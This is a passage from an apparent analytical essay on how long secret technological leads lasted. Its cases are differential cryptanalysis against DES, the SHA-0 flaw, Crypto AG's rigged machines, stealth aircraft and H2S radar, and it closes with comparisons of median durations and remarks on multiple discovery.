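The hard part is getting a predictable difference through to the last rounds, where the attacker can compare it with the ciphertext. The best pattern disturbs three neighbouring tables in every second round, and their output differences are all zero with a probability of 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found ways to bypass a few rounds at the beginning and end, which leaves twelve. The pattern disturbs the tables in six of those, so it holds through all twelve about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, attempts.

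Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, calculates that this attack needs more than 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text. The attacker would have to get the key's owner to encrypt all of it, which would take about five years at a million eight-byte messages a second. Trying all 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys requires more steps, but attackers can do that on their own computers.

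### Why IBM kept the method secret

Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, disclosed that his team had known the method by 1974 as the "T attack" and had built DES to resist it. One design rule was that changing a single input bit of a table must change at least two output bits. Another was that no input difference may lead to the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. That limit is one quarter, the same as the probability in Biham and Shamir's example. A further rule made the three-table pattern less likely.

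IBM published the cipher but not these rules. After discussions with the NSA, the designers concluded that publishing the rules would reveal the method, which worked against many other ciphers, and weaken the American advantage over other countries. Their silence led many people to suspect a trap door, a deliberate weakness that the NSA could exploit. Coppersmith replied that the designers had kept the rules secret because of the "hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses".

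Insiders differ over who strengthened the tables. Coppersmith credits IBM, with technical advice from the NSA. Dickie George, who had evaluated DES for the NSA, told a 2011 conference that the agency itself had to change them, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). Both men took part and had an employer's reputation to protect. But they agree that the changes made DES stronger, and the later public attacks support that claim.

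### Inferring the secret from the cipher

Anyone could study the published tables from the start. By 1976 Martin Hellman and his colleagues at Stanford had worked out several of the design rules from the tables alone, but they did not know what the rules were for.

The purpose became clear only after Biham and Shamir had discovered the attack themselves. They altered DES and found that almost every change weakened it. Reordering its eight tables could reduce the number of chosen messages the attack needed from 2⁴⁷ to about 2³⁸, roughly 500 times fewer. Random tables made the cipher very easy to break, and changing even one entry could weaken it. A design this close to the best available is unlikely to have come about by chance.

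Within days of hearing Shamir's talk, Gilmore (1990) wrote in *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"* that he thought the designers of DES had known this attack or others like it, though he allowed that different design rules might have had the same effect. He also pointed out that the attack was faster than trying every key for 15 rounds of DES but not for the full 16. This second argument is weaker now because Biham and Shamir later improved the attack to work on all 16 rounds.

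The designers confirmed the inference only when Biham and Shamir's book was about to go to press. Counting from 1974, the lead lasted about 16 years if it ended with publication in 1990, or 14 if it ended when Biham and Shamir began this research in 1988. It may have started much earlier. Farquhar (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, recalls an Australian intelligence officer saying that the NSA had known the method since about 1965. The officer was repeating what he thought someone else had said in public, but Farquhar found no record of it, so 1974 is the earliest date with good evidence.

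### Whether the lead shrank

The Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published the next major attack on DES in 1993. His method, *linear cryptanalysis*, looks for sums (modulo 2) of message bits and ciphertext bits that equal 0 slightly more or less than half the time. Each imbalance reveals something about a sum of key bits. Matsui's attack needed 2⁴³ messages, and the attacker did not have to choose them.

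IBM had not tuned the DES tables against linear cryptanalysis. One of its rules kept any single output bit from depending too simply on the input bits. Coppersmith writes that a stronger rule, covering combinations of output bits, would have given more protection, but he did not remember anyone using it. Open researchers had evidently found something that the designers of the 1970s did not know, or that the NSA knew and did not pass on. We can infer little from this about what the NSA knew by 1993.

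Neither method broke DES in practice. The weakness that finally mattered was its short key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. Whitfield Diffie and Hellman had publicly warned about the short key two decades earlier, when DES was new, and estimated that a $20 million machine could search through all the keys in about a day.

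The Secure Hash Algorithm, or SHA, gives a better measure of the NSA's lead in the 1990s. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short number, 160 bits long for SHA, and people sign that number instead of the message. Two messages with the same number are a *collision*, and a forger can move a signature from one to the other. Finding a collision in a sound 160-bit function takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

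The NSA designed SHA, and the government adopted it in May 1993. In April 1994, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a flaw in the algorithm, but gave no details. The corrected 1995 version, SHA-1, differs from the original only in rotating some words of the expanded message by one bit.

Chabaud and Joux published an attack on the original function in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (1998). When SHA-0 expands a message, bits in different positions of a word do not mix, so they could check all 65,536 possible patterns for one position and pick the best. Their attack needed about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly half a million times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ of a random search. The one-bit rotation in SHA-1 mixes the positions, and against it their method was no faster than a random search. This suggests that they had found the flaw the NSA fixed, or something close to it.

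The agency's lead in this case was about four years, a quarter of its lead in differential cryptanalysis. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because outsiders could tell from the correction that a flaw existed and where to look for it. Soviet analysts had similarly found a clue by comparing two versions of the Smyth Report. Still, the NSA had released a flawed design, and public researchers now had the tools to understand its repair.

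The most recent comparison comes from Flame, a spying program that security researchers discovered in May 2012, mainly on computers in Iran. It spread by posing as a Microsoft update, with a signature forged through a collision in MD5, an older hash function. Researchers had published the first MD5 collisions in 2004 and had used a more flexible method to forge a certificate by 2009. Flame's developers, who almost certainly worked for one or more states, used an unpublished variant.

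In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the attack from a single forged certificate. They estimated that each collision took about 2⁴⁹·³ MD5 computations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. The best published attack needed about 2⁴⁴·⁵⁵, 27 times fewer. They concluded that the work took real expertise but showed no sign of superior techniques. But Flame was active by 2010 and perhaps by 2007, so its developers may have started before the public tools appeared in 2009.

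States may also have held back better methods. Matt Blaze told his followers, Network Computing reported, that he would expect agencies to be very reluctant to expose a new technique by putting it in malware. Fillinger and Stevens answer that the attackers had little reason to hold back, because nobody had yet published a way to reconstruct an attack from its results. Anyone worried about exposure could also have used the public tools. Their answer makes a large hidden lead in this area less likely, but it does not apply to other ciphers.

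An internal NSA article from 1989, *Third Party Nations*, shows how insiders saw their position shortly before differential cryptanalysis became publicly known. It describes a debate over whether to share codebreaking methods with friendly countries. Supporters of sharing argued that publications on advanced techniques were multiplying and that good cipher equipment was cheap and easy to buy. Opponents did not deny this, but maintained that the United States still held a "substantial lead" and that other countries used far less than they could have learned from the public literature.

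George said in 2011 that the NSA had lost its monopoly after DES because the standard gave outsiders a serious problem to work on. His account and the shorter lead on SHA make it likely that the gap in mathematics narrowed. The remaining gap cannot be measured, because an attack that an agency still keeps secret provides no date for comparison. Coppersmith refused to say whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew.

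### Crypto AG and the sale of rigged machines

An agency can read messages without a lead in mathematics if it controls the machines that encrypt them. The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the firm for about $5.75 million. The NSA helped design the machines so that their output looked random but NSA analysts could recover the keys far faster than customers believed, sometimes in seconds instead of months. Some friendly governments received secure versions.

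The full story came out in February 2020, when the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported on internal CIA and BND histories. By the CIA's account, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA deciphered in the 1980s came from Crypto AG machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. Intelligence services may exaggerate their successes in their own histories, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the secret ownership later in 2020.

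Customers had reason to be suspicious long before that. Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War of 1982, but a consultant for the firm persuaded Argentine officials that the Americans had broken only an old voice scrambler. In 1986 President Reagan spoke publicly about intercepted Libyan messages. Iran, which used the same supplier, arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing of the scheme, and his complaints after his release led to press reports that the machines were rigged. The *Baltimore Sun* published a detailed account in 1995. Several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran kept buying.

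The advantage lasted partly because the customers could not check what they had bought. A government whose mathematicians could find the flaw would have had less need of a foreign supplier. The firm's location in Switzerland also made its denials believable. It dismissed an engineer who had corrected weaknesses in Syria's machines.

Crypto AG's owners also controlled the usual remedy for a compromised cipher, which was to replace it. Codebreakers lost access when the German navy added a fourth rotor to Enigma and when Moscow changed its ciphers in 1948. But a worried Crypto AG customer was likely to ask the firm for advice or order a newer model, which the NSA could have rigged too.

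The BND sold its share of Crypto AG in 1993 because it feared exposure, while the CIA remained an owner until the firm was broken up in 2018, 48 years after the purchase. The operation was probably producing less intelligence well before then, as governments moved from special encryption machines to software that the firm did not make.

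## Stealth aircraft, publicly known since 1988 and slow to be matched

Stealth aircraft kept most of their value after everyone knew they existed, unlike Crypto AG's machines, which were useful to the CIA only while customers trusted them. A rival that knows an aircraft is hard to see on radar still has to learn to detect it or build one like it. The United States acknowledged its first operational stealth aircraft, the F-117, in November 1988, and China did not fly a stealth fighter until January 2011.

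### Why a 10,000-fold smaller echo shortens detection range tenfold

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. An aircraft's *radar cross-section* measures how strong its echo is, expressed as the area of an imaginary object that would produce the same echo by scattering all the waves that hit it evenly in every direction. Shape and materials affect this area far more than the aircraft's size does, so a large aircraft can have a smaller cross-section than a small one.

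The waves spread out as they travel, so their strength at the aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return and weakens by the square of the distance again. The power that gets back to the radar is therefore proportional to *σ*/*R*⁴, where *σ* is the cross-section and *R* the distance. If the radar needs a certain minimum power to notice an echo, the greatest distance at which it can detect the aircraft is

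*R* = *k* × *σ*^(1/4)

where *k* depends on the radar's power, antenna and sensitivity. Halving the cross-section shortens the range by only 16 per cent. Cutting the range to a tenth means cutting the cross-section to one ten-thousandth.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the air force set out in 1974 to make aircraft much harder for radar to detect, according to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021). Soviet-made air defences had recently destroyed many American-made aircraft in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Shrinking an aircraft to one ten-thousandth of its size would have made it as small as a gnat, so the designers had to keep it roughly the same size and change how it scattered radar waves.

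A tenfold reduction in radar range is enough to open large gaps in a defence. If radars stand 100 kilometres apart and each can detect an ordinary bomber 200 kilometres away, their coverage overlaps. A stealthy bomber that shortens their range to 20 kilometres can fly through gaps 60 kilometres wide. The defender would need radars 10,000 times as powerful to restore the old range through power alone.

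### Shape, materials and a Soviet theory

The aircraft's shape did the most to reduce its radar echo. A flat surface reflects radar waves mainly in one direction, as a mirror reflects light, so the designers tilted the surfaces to send the reflection away from the radar. Coatings that absorb radar waves weakened the remaining echo. Several countries had worked on such materials since the Second World War, and Lockheed had already used them on its SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft.

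Once the main reflection is directed away from the radar, much of the remaining echo comes from edges. The standard theory did not handle edges well because it treated each point on a surface as part of an endless flat sheet. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet defence ministry's main radar institute, worked out a correction and published it openly in Russian, and the US Air Force had it translated. With this correction, engineers could model an aircraft as a collection of simple shapes and use a computer to predict its radar cross-section before building it.

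Accounts differ on which American company benefited most from Ufimtsev's work. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works, recalled in his memoirs that his engineer Denys Overholser found the theory and used it in the software used to shape the company's first stealth aircraft. Westwick writes that the American teams, "especially at Northrop", recognised it as a major breakthrough. Both companies could read the same translation, and both already had experts in radar scattering and their own computer programs for calculating it. The United States had paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s and had built test ranges that could measure very faint radar echoes. The Soviet Union had Ufimtsev's theory first but did not use it to build a stealth aircraft.

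Lockheed put radar experts in charge, and they designed an aircraft made of flat panels. Its aerodynamics were so poor that colleagues nicknamed it the "Hopeless Diamond". Kelly Johnson, the founder of the Skunk Works, thought it would never fly. It flew only because a computer adjusted the controls faster than any pilot could. Northrop gave more influence to its aerodynamics specialists, who preferred curves, and lost the first contest. But the curves suited a long-range bomber, and in 1981 Northrop won the contract for the B-2.

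### From secret programme to public weapon

The Soviet Union learned of the stealth programme by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, from American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. In 1976 the Pentagon moved the work to its highest level of secrecy, but by then the added secrecy could protect only the details.

Lockheed's small prototype, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, twenty months after the company got the contract. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the existence of the stealth programme in 1980. The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. The United States told Britain, its closest ally, about the F-117 in late 1985 and told the public in 1988.

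Secrecy and rumour left outsiders with very little idea of how well the aircraft worked. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 0.000001 to 5 square metres. By the fourth-root rule, a radar would detect an aircraft with the largest cross-section at about 47 times the distance of one with the smallest, so a Soviet planner could not have used the published estimates to work out how closely to space the radars.

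Some American officials saw advantages in revealing the secret. President Reagan's science adviser said that "there's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one. F-117s demonstrated the technology on 17 January 1991, the first night of the Gulf War, when they attacked Baghdad undetected by Iraq's extensive radar network. Iraq shot down no stealth aircraft during the war.

### The F-117 lost over Serbia

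On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a missile hit an F-117 returning to Italy from a target near Belgrade. The pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Darrell Zelko, ejected, and a rescue team picked him up hours later. The missile system had been in service since 1961, and the Americans had not considered it an effective threat, according to The Aviationist's *Here's how the Serbians were able to detect and shoot down* (2016).

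Dragan Matić, the soldier who fired the missiles, later said his unit had detected the aircraft at 50 to 60 kilometres. The Aviationist's *25 Years Ago Today* (2024) adds that the unit switched on its missile-guidance radar for no more than 17 seconds, and that the aircraft was about 13 kilometres away. The short transmission mattered because NATO aircraft carried missiles that homed in on radars.

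Accounts of the incident usually credit the detection to an old search radar with waves about two metres long. Tilted panels work best when much larger than the waves that hit them. Waves as long as the panels bend around the aircraft and scatter in many directions, so the shape hides it less well. If that radar could normally detect a fighter at 200 kilometres, a range of 55 kilometres would mean the F-117's cross-section at this wavelength was about 1/175 of a normal fighter's, rather than 1/10,000. But a long-wave radar is too imprecise to guide a missile, so the crew still had to wait until the aircraft was close and then use the guidance radar briefly.

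The Yugoslav government announced that it would give pieces of the wrecked F-117A to Russia. According to the encyclopedia article *1999 F-117A shootdown*, Russian officials later confirmed that they had examined the wreckage and that it had contributed to their Su-57 fighter. The article describes the claim that China bought parts only as an allegation, while *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) treats it as fact that China obtained the aircraft.

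Laboratories could learn what the coating was made of, how thick it was and how Lockheed had joined the panels from the wreck. The shape was no longer secret, and anyone could read Ufimtsev's theory. But a broken aircraft reveals little about the calculations behind its design or how its makers achieved the necessary precision. The technology also dated from the 1970s. The American general Bruce Carlson predicted that Russia would gain very little from it. The fighter that China flew twelve years later has a quite different shape, with curved surfaces, so its designers probably learned more from the wreck about materials than about the overall design.

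### When the monopoly ended

The F-22, which entered American service in 2005, combined stealth with the speed and manoeuvrability of a fighter. Russia first flew a prototype of the Su-57 in January 2010 and put the aircraft into service at the end of 2020. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. The American lead can be measured in several ways:

| From | To | Length |
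|---|---|---|
| Have Blue's first flight, 1977 | Su-57's first flight, 2010 | 32 years |
| Have Blue's first flight, 1977 | J-20's first flight, 2011 | 33 years |
| F-117 in service, 1983 | J-20 in service, 2017 | 34 years |
| F-22 in service, 2005 | J-20 in service, 2017 | 12 years |
| F-22 in service, 2005 | a rival fighter with equal performance | no agreed end date |
| B-2 in service | a rival stealth bomber in service | 27 years by June 2025, with no end yet |

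Counted from Have Blue, the American monopoly lasted 32 or 33 years, depending on whether the Su-57 counts, since analysts generally consider it less stealthy than the J-20. Both figures may overstate how far behind the rivals were, because the aircraft that ended the monopoly were much more capable than Have Blue. A rival could have built a slow, flat-panelled attack aircraft earlier, but none put one into service.

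The American lead over rivals has lasted longest in bombers. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) pointed out that China had not deployed its planned stealth bomber, the H-20, and that the B-2 had gone unmatched for 27 years. China has made more progress with smaller aircraft of the same general shape. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reported that in November 2026 China showed new footage of the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing drone, and publicised its first live-fire strike. The GJ-11 can attack ground targets, but it is far smaller than the B-2 and cannot replace a long-range bomber.

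### Why stolen designs may not be enough

Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and copied about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. Gilli and Gilli use the Chinese fighter programme to argue that modern weapons have become too complex for a rival to catch up quickly, even through theft on this scale.

By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s, while software grew from 1,000 lines in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22. Every part has to work with the others, and the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 parts form 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs where they do.

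Complexity hinders imitation in two ways. First, an imitator needs laboratories, factories and experienced staff to make use of what it has obtained. Economists call this *absorptive capacity*. In the early twentieth century, a country could draw these resources from civilian industry, since the machine tools that made sewing machines and bicycles could also make cars. No comparable civilian industry exists for stealth. The Soviet Union learned from spies how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. That gap closed when the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union better machines in the early 1980s, which suggests that machines are easier to acquire than experience.

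The other obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Three screws less than an eighth of an inch above the surface could ruin a stealth aircraft's low radar signature. Westwick quotes a Lockheed manager who compared the absorbent coatings to living creatures because they changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. This knowledge is also spread across a whole organisation, so a single defector could give a rival only a fraction of it. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, a much later stealth fighter.

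Even the United States has lost knowledge of this kind. It could not reproduce Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. A 2017 Air Force study found that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

Gilli and Gilli compare the J-20 with an imitation that succeeded. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany produced comparable ships within three to five years, although it had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. The German navy had known about the idea since 1903 but ignored it, and its chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines that gave the *Dreadnought*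 its speed. By 1911 German companies were making turbines as good as the British ones, and six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. At Jutland in 1916, British and German shells hit their targets at similar rates, 2.45 and 2.3 per cent respectively.

China had stolen designs, help from foreign companies and more money, but the J-20 still had serious faults when Gilli and Gilli wrote. Parts of its sides and rear were easy to detect, and small wings near its nose increased its radar cross-section from the front. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, yet the engine it intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the aircraft had to enter service with a weaker one.

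Imitation also saved China little time, since the J-20 and the F-22 each took about twenty years from the start of the programme to service. Gilli and Gilli calculate that the J-20 was only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper, but the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent.

The comparison is less clear-cut than they suggest. They count Germany's three to five years from the completion of the *Dreadnought*, but China's twenty from the start of its own programme. If both counts start when the original entered service, China needed twelve years to field a fighter that was still inferior, which is about two and a half to four times as long as Germany took, rather than four to seven times. Germany also had some of the best steelmakers and chemists in the world in 1906, whereas Chinese factories in the late 1990s had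 built combat aircraft only to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the delay must reflect this weaker starting point, and two cases are not enough to separate its effect from that of complexity.

### The critics and the evidence since 2019

Gilli and Gilli had criticised the work of the political scientist Michael Horowitz, and he and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*). Horowitz had argued earlier that copying a particular piece of hardware is not the hard part of adopting a military innovation. He had also warned that growing links between military and commercial technology could make weapons increasingly "lootable". Gilli and Gilli answer that the most demanding military technologies have few commercial counterparts, so a strong civilian industry helps an imitator less than it used to. Their case is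 persuasive for stealth coatings and fighter engines but weaker for weapons that rely mostly on commercial electronics.

Robert Farley, who also writes on military technology, objected that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of every other country. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth had spread remarkably little for its age. Its scientific principles date from the nineteenth century, and a technology normally becomes easier to copy as it matures. Farley's point suggests that a large country willing to spend heavily can get past obstacles that stop everyone else, but it does not refute their thesis, because the second-place country can still be decades behind the leader.

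China has since progressed faster than a reader of the 2019 article would expect. Gilli and Gilli described the J-20 as not yet fully operational. By December 2026 China had an estimated 500 of them, compared with the 187 F-22s the United States built, according to *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026). China had also launched a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier by catapult, which only the United States had done before. Chen (2026) reported in *What signal is China sending with official footage of sixth-generation fighter?* that China's official military media released a short clip of a still newer fighter in June 2026.

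Gilli and Gilli's scepticism about engines has held up better. Chinese WS-10 engines have replaced the Russian ones in the J-20, but the more powerful WS-15, intended to let the aircraft cruise faster than sound without burning extra fuel in its exhaust, has been slow to arrive. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. At a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026, the upgraded J-20As still had WS-10s. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, says it is unclear how many aircraft have the new engine. He says the WS-15 may have problems, or the latest WS-10s may simply be good enough.

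It is uncertain whether the J-20 now matches the F-22, because the J-20's real radar cross-section is secret and the two aircraft have never fought each other. Balestrieri adds that Chinese pilots trail American ones and that China last fought a war in 1979. But 500 slightly inferior fighters could be worth more in a war than 187 better ones, so the American military advantage may have shrunk even if the J-20 has not caught up.

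### Better radars and missiles as an alternative to copying

Rivals may have been slow to copy stealth partly because they did not need it. An attacker needs stealth to get through air defences, but a country that mainly wants to protect its own territory can spend the money on radars and missiles instead. Serbia, which could not have built an F-117, shot one down with a missile system almost forty years old.

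Gilli and Gilli accept that countermeasures can work very well, but point out that they only remove the enemy's advantage. A country that wants to control the air beyond its borders still needs capable aircraft of its own. China's heavy investment in stealth fighters fits this distinction. China was also trying hard to build its own engines, so a choice not to pursue them cannot explain why they took so long.

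Choice and circumstance explain more of the earlier delay. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, about twenty years after Have Blue flew, and the J-20 first flew a dozen or so years later. More than half of the American monopoly had therefore passed before China seriously tried to end it. Soviet military theorists recognised the importance of stealth early, perhaps more clearly than the Americans, but their country dissolved in 1991. America's richest allies had less reason to develop their own stealth fighters, since they could rely on American protection and later buy the F-35.

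## The durations compared

The American lead in stealth aircraft lasted about eight times as long as the lead in atomic bombs. But the Soviet Union knew of the stealth programme before the first aircraft flew, whereas Japan learned of the bomb only when it was dropped on Hiroshima. The table compares the main cases by each measure.

| Case | Sole possession | Concealment from the target | Public disclosure | Main cause of ending |
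|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | at least 12 years 5 months | at least 12 years 5 months | 1974 | end of the war |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years 6 weeks | 3 weeks | August 1945 | Soviet crash programme, helped by spies |
| Hydrogen bomb | 3 years 3 weeks | none | January 1950 (programme) | Soviet programme |
| Venona | at least 34 years | none | July 1995 | useful material ran out |
| Public-key cryptography | 3 years 4½ months | no target | December 1997 | independent rediscovery |
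| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years | up to 16 years | 1990 | independent rediscovery |
| Flaw in the first SHA | about 4 years | no target | 1994 (flaw), 1998 (attack) | independent rediscovery |
| Crypto AG | at least 48 years | about 25 years | February 2020 | customers moved to software |
| Stealth aircraft | 33 years | none | 1980 (programme) | Chinese development |

"At least" marks a monopoly that ended without any rival being known to have matched it. The count for Ultra starts with the Polish break in December 1932, and the count for Venona starts with the first phrase read from a KGB message in July 1946. The count of Crypto AG's concealment ends with the detailed press report of 1995, although some customers had doubts earlier and others kept buying afterwards.

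Sole possession is an awkward measure for codebreaking, because the target can already read its own messages and doesn't need to match the codebreaker. In the three mathematical cases (public-key cryptography, differential cryptanalysis and the SHA flaw), the lead is measured against the open research community. A foreign agency could have found differential cryptanalysis in 1980 and kept it secret, so the 16 years are only a lead over published work.

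Among the leads that a rival ended, the lead in stealth technology lasted longest and the lead in the hydrogen bomb shortest. Crypto AG, differential cryptanalysis and Ultra rank highest for length of concealment, and stealth technology ranks lowest. Crypto AG (about 50 years), Venona (49) and Ultra (about 41) stayed secret from the public longest. Public-key cryptography follows at 24 years, although GCHQ's lead over other researchers was one of the shortest.

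### How much the median depends on a few cases

Six of the nine leads ended when someone matched them, and the median length of those six is just over four years. That median makes monopolies look shorter than they were, because it leaves out Ultra, Venona and Crypto AG, which each lasted more than 12 years before ending in some other way.

The median of all nine cases is Ultra, at 12 years 5 months, but that figure is a minimum. If the war had continued and Enigma had stayed readable for another four years, Ultra would have outlasted differential cryptanalysis, and the median would have been 16 years. The median of the nine is therefore between 12 and 16 years, three or four times the median of the six. The two medians differ this much because no case lasted between about four and twelve years, so adding or dropping one or two cases moves the median across that gap.

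### Which secrets get onto the list

Historians write about secrets that lasted and had large effects. They rarely devote a book to a device that the enemy captured in its first week, so a list of well-known cases will tend to overstate how long secrets last.

Secrets that nobody has released cause the opposite error. If outsiders had not rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, it would probably be missing from the table, although the lead would by now have passed fifty years. The United States held seven of the nine monopolies, alone or with partners, and Britain had a part in the other two. Comparable Soviet or Chinese secrets may exist in closed archives. Nobody can count the forgotten cases or the unreleased ones, so it is impossible to say which error is larger.

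### H2S, a secret lost within days

H2S was a British radar that showed bomber crews a rough map of the ground through cloud and darkness. It used a magnetron, a valve that produced powerful radio waves about 9 centimetres long. According to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*, the British decided in August 1942 to redesign H2S around the magnetron, had built 50 sets by Christmas, and first used it in a raid on Hamburg on 30 January 1943.

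Three days later, on the evening of 2 February, a German night fighter shot down a Stirling bomber on its way to Cologne. It crashed near Hendrik-Ido-Ambacht, south-east of Rotterdam, and the wreck contained the first H2S set the Germans captured, according to ASN's *Occurrence # 52190*, an entry in a database of air accidents. The Germans named the device "Rotterdam".

Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, follows the German response through the minutes of a committee that first met on 22 February, 20 days after the crash. The committee decided to build six exact copies of the British set, so that British and German parts would be interchangeable. On 1 June its members saw the first of the six, with the wiring almost complete. By 22 June engineers had tested a set on top of a bunker in Berlin and in an aircraft at 6,000 metres.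 That set consisted mainly of original British modules, but Telefunken, the electronics company leading the work, was also delivering copies.

Sole possession lasted at most ten months, counting from the British redesign to this test, or about six, counting from Christmas 1942. A stricter standard of possession would make the lead longer. According to the July minutes, the German set had a range of 6 kilometres, when at least 20 should have been possible. German production was also slow, at about five or six copied magnetrons a week in June, and the factory that made most of them was destroyed around September. Bauer blames bombing and a shortage of engineers, and rejects the idea that the Germans did not understand the technology.

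German engineers may also have had a head start. Bernard Lovell, a physicist who worked on H2S, said in an interview for Web of Stories that he met a German colleague who had collected the wreckage for Telefunken as a young man. Lovell asked whether he had been surprised, and the man answered, "Not particularly." Lovell was recalling a dinner conversation long after the war, but his account fits the minutes of March 1943, in which the Germans compared the British magnetron with one of their own.

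The Germans could reduce the value of H2S without a finished copy. By 19 May their navy had five working receivers, called Naxos, that could pick up H2S transmissions. The receivers warned of approaching aircraft, which was especially useful to submarines.

Adding H2S as a tenth case lowers the median to between eight and ten years. An eleventh case as short would lower it to just over four years.

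### Earlier attempts at a list

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important. The second country trailed the first by 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles, and 60 for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. The median is 20 months, well below any median from the nine cases above.

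Much of the difference is probably due to Bostrom's choice of races, in which both sides were trying hard. His figures for later countries show how much this choice matters. The United States put a person in space one month after the Soviet Union, but China, the third country to do so, took until 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union.

Bostrom also gives much older examples. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years and put to death anyone who revealed the techniques. Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years after the Chinese. He concludes that technology now spreads faster, which is surely right over such long periods. There is no steady trend within the twentieth century, however, since the stealth monopoly, which began in 1977, outlasted every gap in his table.

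Software is harder to compare, as Bostrom acknowledges, because developers release it in stages and competing products do different things. Katja Grace proposed measuring the gaps between modern software projects anyway, and finding out whether those gaps stay small because engineers talk to one another and change employers.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, asked readers of an online forum for examples of companies or research projects that were about three or more years ahead of their nearest competitors. He was not much interested in niche technologies that nobody else wanted. Readers suggested Google's search engine and Xerox's PARC laboratory, which developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s. One reader claimed a lead of more than ten years for a little-known kind of software for analysing spatial data. Kokotajlo had hoped for statistics,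 but these answers were anecdotes.

One reader objected that a huge lead is often hard to distinguish from a project that nobody else thinks worth pursuing. NASA could claim to be 50 years ahead in sending people to the Moon, and the reader put stealth aircraft in the same category. The objection applies to roughly the first twenty years of the stealth monopoly, but not to the period after China began seriously trying to end it.

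### How often others make the same discovery

A secret idea stays exclusive only until someone else has it, and people have often had the same idea at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), calls such cases common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, reports that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264.

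Merton had gone further in 1961 and suggested that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently more than once, so a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates this with Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many findings that other scientists later rediscovered. If Merton was right, someone else will eventually discover even the best-kept scientific secret.

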